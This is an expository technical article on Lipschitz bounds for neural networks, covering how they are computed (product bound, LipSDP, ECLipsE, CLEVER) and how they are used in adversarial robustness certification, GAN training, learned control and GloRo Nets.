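# Lipschitz bounds as a test of stability in adversarial robustness, GAN training and learned control

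## Lipschitz constants and three meanings of stability

A Lipschitz bound is a proven limit on how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. Researchers compute such bounds for neural networks to defend classifiers against deliberately chosen perturbations, to train generative adversarial networks (GANs, pairs of networks that together learn to produce realistic images), and to control machines such as drones with learned controllers. Each of these fields uses the bound to argue that something is stable, but they differ in what that thing is and in what "stable" means.

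In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust classifiers, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the Lipschitz condition to an 1864 paper on Fourier series by Rudolf Lipschitz. About a decade later, he used it to answer the question of when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

### The constant and its variants

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

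‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Any number that is provably at least this large is a Lipschitz bound. For a neural network of realistic size, researchers usually know only a bound.

The sine function has Lipschitz constant 1, because its slope never exceeds 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line, since it gets steeper without limit, but between −3 and 3 its constant is 6. This is a local Lipschitz constant, the constant of a function restricted to a region. With neural networks the region is typically a ball around one input, and the local constant there can be far below the global one but never above it. Attention layers, the core component of large language models, have only local constants, because they multiply the input by itself, much as x² does. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and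 O'Riordan, 2026) reviews several bounds for attention inside a ball, all of which grow with the size of the input.

The double bars in the definition stand for a norm, which measures the length of a vector, and the Lipschitz constant depends on which norm is used. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and one simple function adds them all up. Its constant is 1 if the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers (the ℓ1 norm), about 55 (√3072) if it is the ordinary Euclidean distance (ℓ2), and 3,072 if it is the largest change to any single number (ℓ∞). Delattre (2025), in *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning*, calls the usual choice of ℓ2 conventional but ultimately arbitrary, and advises picking the norm that fits the perturbations one wants to guard against. Distances below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

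For a differentiable function with a single number as output, the Lipschitz constant L equals the largest length that its gradient reaches anywhere, provided the domain is convex. The gradient's length cannot exceed L because it is the limit of the ratio |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ as y approaches x from the steepest direction. Conversely, the total change in f along the straight line from x to y is the slope added up along the way, which is at most the largest gradient length times the distance. Convexity ensures that this line stays inside the domain. Many networks have kinks where no gradient exists, but the result still holds for them. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, invoke Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero. For functions with several outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix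 of all partial derivatives, takes the place of the gradient.

Computing gradients at many inputs and keeping the largest norm gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it can refute a claimed upper bound but cannot prove one. The same is true of using an optimiser to search for the steepest point, as Delattre points out for local constants.

### From single layers to a network

A basic feed-forward network alternates linear layers with simple nonlinear functions called activations. A linear layer computes Wx + b for a weight matrix W and a fixed vector b. The difference between its outputs at x and y is W(x − y), because b cancels. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. In Euclidean distance, this factor is the largest singular value of W, or its spectral norm. The constant is easier to compute in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.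 *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) gives it as the largest absolute column sum of W for ℓ1 and the largest absolute row sum for ℓ∞.

The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is zero or one, so its Lipschitz constant is one. Other activations have different constants, though people often assume they are one too. Luo and colleagues derive 1/4 for the sigmoid, 1/2 for softmax and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Using one for the sigmoid or softmax still gives a valid bound because it overestimates the constant. But one is too low for GELU, which Delattre lists among the functions with constant one. In a stack of twenty GELU layers whose matrices all have spectral norm one, the factors of 1.13 raise the bound from one to more than eleven.

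They multiply because of how Lipschitz functions compose. If f has constant K and g has constant M, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ M · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ M · K · ‖x − y‖.

Applying this layer by layer to a ReLU network gives the product bound, under which the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. A residual block x + φ(x) adds its input to the output of φ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most one plus that of φ.

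The product bound can be very loose. Suppose the first layer multiplies by A = diag(10, 0.1) and the second by B = diag(0.1, 10). Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But B shrinks the coordinate that A stretches and stretches the one that A shrinks, so their product is the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU between them does not raise this constant, so the bound is 100 times too large. If the second layer were another copy of A, both layers would stretch the same coordinate and the bound would be exact. Scaman and Virmaux show that the product is exact for a network only if every activation layer maps the direction that one matrix stretches most onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most. They expect this condition to fail in practice. Tighter bounds exist, but they take more computation.

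Even the product bound requires the spectral norm of every layer, and for an m × m matrix the classical algorithms take on the order of m³ operations. Power iteration is the usual shortcut:

1. Start with a random vector v of length one.
2. Multiply v by W, then by the transpose of W, and rescale the result to length one.
3. Repeat step 2 a number of times, then take ‖Wv‖ as the estimate.

Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. For W = diag(2, 1), whose largest singular value is 2, and a start halfway between the axes, the estimate is 1.58 before the first round, 1.955 after it and 1.997 after the second. Luo and colleagues give the error after T rounds as of order (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. For convolutional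 layers, whose full matrix is too large to write out, Gouk and colleagues replace the two multiplications with a forward and a backward pass through the layer. The method takes little enough computation to run during training. The algorithm in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) applies it to every weight matrix at every update and reuses the vector from the previous update.

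The power-iteration estimate approaches the spectral norm of W from below, because the spectral norm is the most that W can stretch a unit vector. A product of these estimates is therefore not guaranteed to be a Lipschitz bound.

### A decision that does not change

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make image classifiers fail with changes that people can hardly see. They took a correctly classified image and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that produced a different label. They succeeded for every network and image they tried, and called the results "adversarial examples". Random noise was far less effective. In their tests on handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, left the digits barely legible, but about half were still classified correctly.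 Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. In the pixel-adding function above, for example, changing each of the 3,072 numbers by an invisible 0.01 in the same direction moves the sum by about 31.

Stability here means that the decision stays the same throughout a ball around the input. Brau and colleagues call a classifier ε-robust at x if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. This definition does not depend on the true label, so a classifier can be stable at x even if it is wrong there. The field therefore counts only test images that are both correctly classified and provably stable.

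The Lipschitz bound applies to the classifier's scores, one number per class, from which it picks the largest. The bound cannot apply to the label itself, because the label jumps from one class to another at a boundary, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. If the largest score exceeds the others by a wide enough margin and the scores can change only slowly, no small perturbation can change the label. Dividing the margin by a multiple of the bound gives a radius within which the label stays the same.

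Szegedy and colleagues also introduced the product bound to this debate and were apparently the first to compute it for a neural network. The values were large, and Brau and colleagues read that as an explanation of why nearly identical images can get very different scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network with a large bound can still have a small Lipschitz constant, as the two diagonal matrices show.

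### Training that settles

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample, for instance an image. The discriminator D takes a sample, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it is real. Training pulls the two in opposite directions on one quantity,

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E is the average over real samples x in the first term and over noise z in the second. Updates to the discriminator push this quantity up, and updates to the generator push it down. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, describes the arrangement as a game rather than an optimisation problem, because each network's cost depends on parameters that only the other network's updates can change. The solution of a game is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can improve by moving alone. In the original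 GAN analysis, as *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) summarises it, that point is unique and the discriminator outputs one half there: it can no longer tell real from generated.

GAN training can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Stability here means that training reaches the equilibrium, or at least that repeated updates bring the parameters of both networks closer to it when they start nearby. Some authors use the term more loosely. Delattre, for example, calls training stable if small disturbances to the inputs, parameters or gradients do not drastically change its outcome.

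The simplest guarantee that a repeated process settles is that each step is a contraction, a map from a space to itself with Lipschitz constant below one. Each step then shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor, and every starting point converges to the same fixed point. The map x ↦ x/2 + 1 has constant one half; starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, approaching 2. Contraction is sufficient but not necessary. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral norm of about 10, so one multiplication can lengthen a vector about tenfold, yet repeated multiplication shrinks every vector towards zero.

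GAN training repeats an update that maps the current parameters of both networks to the next ones. Practitioners impose the Lipschitz bound on a different function, the discriminator with its parameters held fixed, which maps an image to a score. Training does not feed that score back in as an image, so a constant below one does not make the discriminator a contraction in any useful sense. The bound affects training indirectly, because the generator's updates use the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the image, and the bound caps the length of that gradient. In the Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator outputs an unbounded score and is called a critic, the bound also matters because the training loss approximates a distance between real and generated data only if the critic is Lipschitz.

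### A state that returns

In control theory, the plant is the physical or simulated system to be controlled, such as a pendulum or a drone. Its state x changes over time in a way that depends on x and on an input u, such as a motor torque. A controller π, called a policy in reinforcement learning, observes the state and computes u = π(x). The plant and controller form a closed loop because the controller's output changes the state it observes next, so an error can grow or die out over time. For example, suppose the next state is 2x + u, so that without any input the state doubles at every step. With the controller u = −1.5x, the next state is 0.5x, and any initial error halves at every step.

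In learned control, stability means that the state returns to an equilibrium after a disturbance. For nonlinear plants, this often holds only for some starting states, which make up the region of attraction. The standard way to prove stability is with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory of the closed loop. For the toy loop, V(x) = x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value at every step. The decrease can be checked at each state without solving for the trajectories. If V decreases throughout the set of states where V is below some level c, a trajectory that starts in that set stays there and approaches the equilibrium.

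Steady disturbances such as wind weaken the stability guarantee. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) require the Lyapunov function V to decrease only outside a small ball around the equilibrium. The state then ends up near the equilibrium and stays there, but may not reach it. If the disturbance and the ball's radius are both zero, the ordinary guarantee of convergence to the equilibrium holds.

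In learned control, the Lipschitz bound usually applies to the controller, as a map from state to input. In the toy loop, the controller has constant 1.5 and the closed loop has constant 0.5, and calculating the second from the first requires knowing the plant. Any argument from a bounded controller to a stable loop therefore also needs information about the plant. The small-gain theorem, for example, uses a bound on how much the plant amplifies signals. Wei and colleagues train a second bounded network to serve as the Lyapunov function V. The size of this network's bound doesn't by itself indicate stability, because any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function. They use the bound to limit how sharply V can curve between the states they check, which makes the decrease condition faster to verify.

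## AlexNet and the difficulty of computing a tight bound

AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Szegedy and colleagues fooled it, among other networks, with adversarial examples and looked for an explanation in its weights. For each fully connected layer, they computed the spectral norm of the weight matrix. For each convolutional layer, they used the Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into a smaller matrix for each spatial frequency, and took the largest norm among these matrices. The resulting Lipschitz bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones.

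The product of these eight numbers is about 793,000, so in theory the weights alone could amplify a perturbation by that factor before it reaches the scores. The product is not quite a bound for the whole network, because it leaves out AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which rescale activations by their overall size and have their own bound.

Szegedy and colleagues said their values were consistent with the adversarial examples they had found, but warned that large bounds do not imply that such examples exist. They added that small bounds guarantee that none can appear, but this is true only if the bounds are small relative to the margin. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 793,000 would reduce the product to one without changing any predicted label, so every adversarial example would still work.

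### The gap between lower and upper estimates

Finding out how loose an upper bound is requires a lower bound. Khromov and Singh, in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), compare the product bound with the simplest lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm over a finite sample of data. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the two.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed both the product bound and a lower estimate for the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. The product bound was about 2,510. For the lower estimate, they took 500 photographs and, for each one, removed the neurons it left inactive. The product of the remaining matrices describes the network's behaviour very close to that photograph, and its spectral norm is the local Lipschitz constant there. The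 largest of the 500 values was 1.44, about 1/1,700 of the product bound. Zou and colleagues attributed the gap to misaligned layers, as in the example of the two diagonal matrices, and to ReLU and max-pooling, which tend to bring vectors closer together.

They consider 1.44 nearly tight, partly because images from a single class covered the same range of values as the full sample. This is weak evidence at best, because the input has about 150,000 dimensions and they did not search for unusually steep points. The true constant could be well above 1.44.

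Zou and colleagues also compared a million random pairs of photographs. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance was 0.0073, about 1/200 of 1.44. The photographs in a pair are far apart, and the steepest direction varies from image to image, so the output does not keep changing at its fastest rate along the path between them. A low ratio between distant photographs is therefore little evidence of stability against small, well-aimed changes. When they moved 50 images along their steepest directions, a change of roughly 1% of the image's length altered AlexNet's label.

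For networks with only two inputs, a fine grid search comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux trained several such ReLU networks, with 20 neurons per layer, and compared the grid search with the product bound and with SeqLip, their refinement of that bound. SeqLip accounts for how far each activation layer can align the most-stretched directions of the weight matrices on either side of it.

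| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is five times the true Lipschitz constant at four layers and more than 1,100 times the constant at ten. The constant grows much less than the product does. On their copy of AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux got 36.2 million from the product and about 5.5 million from SeqLip, and they left open how close either number is to the true constant.

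### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is linear for a fixed pattern of active neurons (slope one) and blocked neurons (slope zero), and its Lipschitz constant is then the spectral norm of a matrix. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is the largest of these norms over all patterns that inputs can produce. A hundred neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

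Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Their proof uses a network whose output is the sum of its hidden neurons, so its gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every pattern of active neurons occurs for some input, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing a subset of them. Finding that subset amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the constant of every such network in polynomial time.

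This rules out a fast exact method for all networks. It does not rule out upper bounds much tighter than the product.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to bound all slope patterns at once without listing them. Their method, LipSDP, starts from two arbitrary inputs x and y. Let aᵢ be the difference between the two values that enter neuron i, and dᵢ the difference between the two values that leave it. Because the activation's slope lies between zero and one, dᵢ lies between zero and aᵢ, and therefore

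dᵢ(aᵢ − dᵢ) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint on each neuron. In a network with one hidden layer, a = W₀(x − y), and the output changes by W₁d. The aim is to find the smallest ρ for which ‖W₁d‖² ≤ ρ‖x − y‖² always holds. It is enough to find non-negative multipliers λᵢ such that

‖W₁d‖² − ρ‖x − y‖² + 2 Σ λᵢdᵢ(aᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors x − y and d. For differences that the network can actually produce, the sum is at least zero, so the inequality survives without it and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. The left-hand side is a quadratic form, and it is never positive exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ subject to this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can solve to its global minimum. Deeper networks need the constraints of all their layers in one large matrix. Control theorists use the same constraints to analyse feedback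 loops with a neural controller.

In the earlier example of diag(10, 0.1) followed by a ReLU and diag(0.1, 10), the product bound is 100 times too large. LipSDP gives the exact bound, ρ = 1, with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 100. This version, LipSDP-Neuron, uses one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer, which takes less computation, uses one multiplier for a whole layer, and its best bound in this example is about 50.

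On handwritten-digit classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and CPLip. SeqLip also lacks a guarantee on larger networks, where it relies on a greedy search that can return a value below the true constant. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that their bounds almost coincide with the true constants, but this is questionable because they use the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices as a lower limit on the constant. That norm is a valid lower limit only if some input puts every neuron at slope one. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has constant 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. LipSDP's bound can never be below this norm, because its constraints allow every slope to be one. A bound close to the norm is therefore about as good as LipSDP can get, but the true constant may still be lower.

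A third version, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints between pairs of neurons and was supposed to be the most accurate, but the bounds it returns can be too small. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a network that approximates a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. The extra constraints let the method return an arbitrarily small "bound" for this network. The other two versions remain valid.

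Running time is the main obstacle. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. To handle a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes, Fazlyab and colleagues had to split it into five-layer pieces and multiply the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying bounds layer by layer.

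### Faster and local versions

*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) avoids working with LipSDP's large matrix. The matrix's only non-zero blocks lie on the diagonal and between neighbouring layers, so ECLipsE can replace the condition on the whole matrix with a chain of small conditions, one per layer, without losing accuracy. It then chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, which loses a little accuracy because a choice made for an early layer may be a poor one for later layers. For n layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that running time grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP and nm⁴ for ECLipsE. A variant called ECLipsE-Fast replaces each layer's small semidefinite program with a formula, which reduces this to nm³.

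In the ECLipsE paper's tests with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron did not finish within 15 minutes on 30 layers, and LipSDP-Layer did not on 50 layers. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds on 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, while ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the width reached 300. Where LipSDP also finished, the bounds from the ECLipsE methods were close to its bounds. However, these deep networks had random weights, and the trained networks in the tests had only three layers of at most 400 neurons each. By comparison, AlexNet's first fully connected layer connects 9,216 inputs to 4,096 neurons. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying the layers' norms.

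Another way to tighten the bound is to compute it only for a ball around one input. For such a ball, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) works out layer by layer which values can reach each neuron. If a ReLU's input stays positive throughout the ball, its slope is one, and if it stays negative, the slope is zero. Narrower slope ranges give tighter bounds. On very small balls, the bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is the smallest value they could have.

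According to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), local constants can be computed in polynomial time to any desired accuracy once the radius is small enough, so NP-hardness is not an obstacle at that scale. However, tracking the neurons' ranges becomes uninformative on large regions, because most neurons can switch on or off there and their slope ranges widen back to the full interval from zero to one.

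Even a perfect estimate of the Lipschitz constant would not make an ordinary classifier provably robust. Brau and colleagues point out that standard training does not push the decision boundary away from the inputs. Methods such as GloRo Nets therefore build the bound into training.

### CLEVER and the trouble with sampling

Sampling gradients is much cheaper than any of these programs and works on large networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), turned it into a robustness score called CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). For a given input, it works as follows:

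1. Choose a rival class and a ball of radius R around the input. Let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of the rival.
2. Draw batches of random points from the ball and record the largest gradient norm of g in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of g's local Lipschitz constant.
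4. Divide the value of g at the input by this estimate, and cap the result at R, since the estimate covers only the ball.

The score is the smallest result over all rival classes. For example, if g is 6 at the input and the estimated constant is 3, the result for that rival is 2, provided R is at least 2. If 3 were a proven upper bound, no change smaller than 2 could make the rival win. The largest sampled gradient is usually below the true maximum, and the fit in step 3 is meant to correct for this. Extreme value theory justifies the choice of distribution, but the fitted end point can still be too low.

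Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A successful attack shows only that the smallest harmful perturbation is no larger than the one it found. A security guarantee needs a lower bound on the size of that perturbation, and CLEVER only estimates one. The failure is most obvious with gradient masking, where a network's gradients reveal little about how its output changes nearby. In the extreme case of a staircase function, the gradient is zero on every step, so random sampling would give an estimated Lipschitz constant of zero and a CLEVER score at the cap R, even if the next step down changes the label.

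*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), the CLEVER team's reply, explains that the method computes gradients from the raw class scores, before the final function converts them into probabilities, so saturation of that function cannot hide a slope. The method also samples many randomly perturbed images, so some are likely to fall outside a region with masked gradients. For staircase-like layers, such as a defence that reduces an image's colour depth, the paper substitutes the gradient of a differentiable approximation.

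The reply addresses several common forms of masking but does not refute Goodfellow's main point. Showing that something is "likely" does not prove it, and a network can be steep in a region so small that random samples almost never reach it. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples similarly, as low-probability pockets that are hard to find by sampling around an image.

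## GloRo Nets: certifying a classifier from its margin

The CLEVER score divides one class's lead over another by an estimate of how fast that lead can change. Dividing by a proven bound instead gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. GloRo Nets (short for "globally robust") are classifiers trained to have large certified radii.

### The margin certificate

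Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, L a Lipschitz bound on F in Euclidean distance, y the predicted class and j any rival. A change δ to the input moves the score vector by some vector d, whose length is at most L‖δ‖. For a given length of d, the lead of y over j shrinks most when y's score falls, j's rises by the same amount, and all other scores stay put. Each of the two scores then moves by ‖d‖/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2‖d‖. Therefore

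F_y(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ) ≥ F_y(x) − F_j(x) − √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

The margin is the gap between the highest and the second-highest score, so it is the smallest of these leads. No rival can catch up as long as

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

Suppose the two highest scores are 4.0 and 2.5, so the margin is 1.5. With L = 1, the certified radius is about 1.06. With L = 20, it is about 0.053. The usual test radius for small colour photographs is 36/255, or about 0.141, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of this size can change a single colour value by 36 of the 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 image by about 0.65 of a level each. With a margin of 1.5, L has to be below about 7.5 to pass this test, so the classifier with L = 1 passes and the one with L = 20 fails. A classifier can fail the test even when no adversarial example exists within the test radius.

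Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. They used a proven bound on the local Lipschitz constant, which CLEVER later estimated by sampling. They objected to global Lipschitz constants because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. These sharp changes determine the global constant, even if no data lie there. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. However, they derived the local bound only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and the computation grows quickly with depth.

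The version with L and √2 comes from *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018). The paper also uses it in training, adding √2 · L · c to every score except the correct one before computing the loss. The correct score must then exceed the others by a margin large enough to certify a radius of c. On a small convolutional network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation of 0.97 that an attack needed against the ordinarily trained network. On a 16-layer network for photographs of house numbers, the median certified radius was only 0.029, and accuracy fell from about 98.3% to 96.4%.

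### Training with a "not certified" class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made the certificate part of the classifier's output. For a chosen radius ε, a GloRo Net works as follows:

1. Compute the class scores and find the highest one, for class j.
2. To the score of every rival i, add K_ij · ε, where K_ij is a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the scores of j and i.
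3. Use the largest of these sums as the score of an extra class, "not certified".

If the extra class wins, the network gives no answer. Otherwise its answer is certified at radius ε. In the example above, K_ij is at most √2 · L, so at radius 36/255 the extra class scores about 2.70 for L = 1 and about 6.49 for L = 20. Only the first is below the top class's 4.0, so only the answer for L = 1 is certified. K_ij can be smaller than √2 · L. It is the product of the spectral norms of all layers but the last, times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer.

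The extra class is necessary because any useful classifier has inputs next to a decision boundary, where it can't be robust. It covers a strip around each boundary. If every prediction of an ordinary class is certified at radius ε/2, two inputs at most ε apart can never get different ordinary classes, because their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both and would have to belong to both classes. This property is called global robustness, and GloRo Nets are named after it.

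Leino and colleagues label each training image as usual and treat "not certified" as a class that is always wrong. An ordinary classification loss then penalises the network unless its answer is both correct and certified. Gradient descent can reduce this loss by raising the margin or by lowering the bound K_ij, which is a product of spectral norms and falls as they shrink. Lipschitz-margin training applies its penalty to every wrong class, including those whose boundaries are far from the image, whereas the GloRo loss adds a single score, set by the class that comes closest to overtaking the predicted one.

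The loss also tightens the bound, because it depends on the computed product rather than the true constant. In the earlier example, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) have a product bound of 100, but two identity matrices compute the same function with a bound of 1. An ordinary loss is the same for both pairs, whereas the GloRo loss is much lower for the second.

Leino and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). Their main measure was certified robust accuracy (CRA), the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius. They also ran adversarial attacks on the networks and used an optimiser to search for pairs of inputs whose outputs differ greatly relative to the distance between them, which gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

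| Test set | Radius | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | CRA | Lower estimate of constant | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 11.0 | 15.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% | 5.9 | 12.5 |

The lower estimate is about 83% of the upper bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, it was only 0.3% of the bound, at about 140 against 54,000. GloRo training therefore removed most of the looseness that made the product bound useless on AlexNet. Some looseness remains, though part of the gap may come from the search for the lower estimate, which gets harder as inputs get larger. If the lower estimate on CIFAR-10 were the true constant, using it would raise CRA from 58% to 64%.

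An ordinary network of the same design had a CRA of zero on all three data sets. Its plain accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.7%, about nine points higher than the GloRo Net's. The true share of images that a network classifies both correctly and robustly lies between its CRA and its accuracy under attack. For about 11% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the attack on the GloRo Net failed but the network could not certify its prediction.

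These results clearly improved on Lipschitz-margin training, which had reached 38.1% on CIFAR-10, and on a method with local bounds, which had reached 51.3%. But two methods that build networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most one scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10, at 58.7% and 59.1%, and later networks of that type have scored much higher. Part of GloRo's gain came from its activation function, MinMax, which sorts the values of each pair of neurons. With ReLU instead, CRA on CIFAR-10 was 51.0%.

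Certification takes almost no time, because the global bound stays the same after training. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images in 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, took more than ten hours. Smoothing usually certifies more images, but with a small probability of error.

### Can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

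The accuracy that robust training costs has led some researchers to suspect that the two goals conflict. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that they don't have to. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and predict the class with the smallest value. For an input that belongs to class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so f_y stays below 1 and the others stay above it. This classifier makes no mistakes and is robust at every data point up to radius r.

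Yang and colleagues then measured the separation in real data sets, using the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞) as the distance. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so r is 0.106, more than three times the usual ℓ∞ test radius of 0.031. The other three data sets were also separated by more than twice their test radius, after the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

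This also answers Hein and Andriushchenko's objection to global constants. The distance to a set cannot change faster than the input moves, so each f_i has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r everywhere, including between the classes. A robust classifier's answer must change there, but it can change gradually across a gap of 2r. Leino and colleagues prove a similar result for finite data sets. If a classifier's local constants certify a set of points at radius ε, there is another classifier that gives the same answers on those points and whose global constant certifies all of them.

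The argument shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training can find it. The function f depends on every member of every class, including images that nobody has collected. On a finite sample, it only memorises the training images. Even randomly shuffled labels would satisfy the condition if no two images were too close together, and nobody could learn to predict those labels on new images. Yang and colleagues are aware of this gap, and found that the most robust training methods had large differences between training and test accuracy. Dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed the difference for some of these methods. They conclude that current methods cause the trade-off. The separation between classes makes that conclusion plausible but does not prove it.

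The Euclidean distance between two images is at least their ℓ∞ distance, so the ℓ∞ measurement guarantees a Euclidean separation of only 0.212 on CIFAR-10. A radius of 36/255 requires a separation of 0.282. The real Euclidean separation is probably much larger, because different photographs usually differ in many pixels, but the ℓ∞ figures do not establish this.

### Errors in the certifier

A program that computes the margin certificate can be wrong even though the certificate rests on a theorem. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the GloRo reference implementation and found three ways to make it certify outputs that are not robust. Two were bugs, in the calculation of the Lipschitz bounds and in the comparison of scores, and the third came from rounding.

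To demonstrate the first, they took an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and altered its weights so that its true Lipschitz constants barely changed but the program miscalculated them. The program then gave a CRA of 98.42% at radius 1.58, compared with 62.8% for Leino and colleagues' best network. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test points, all of which the program had certified. The true figure is therefore at most about 13%.

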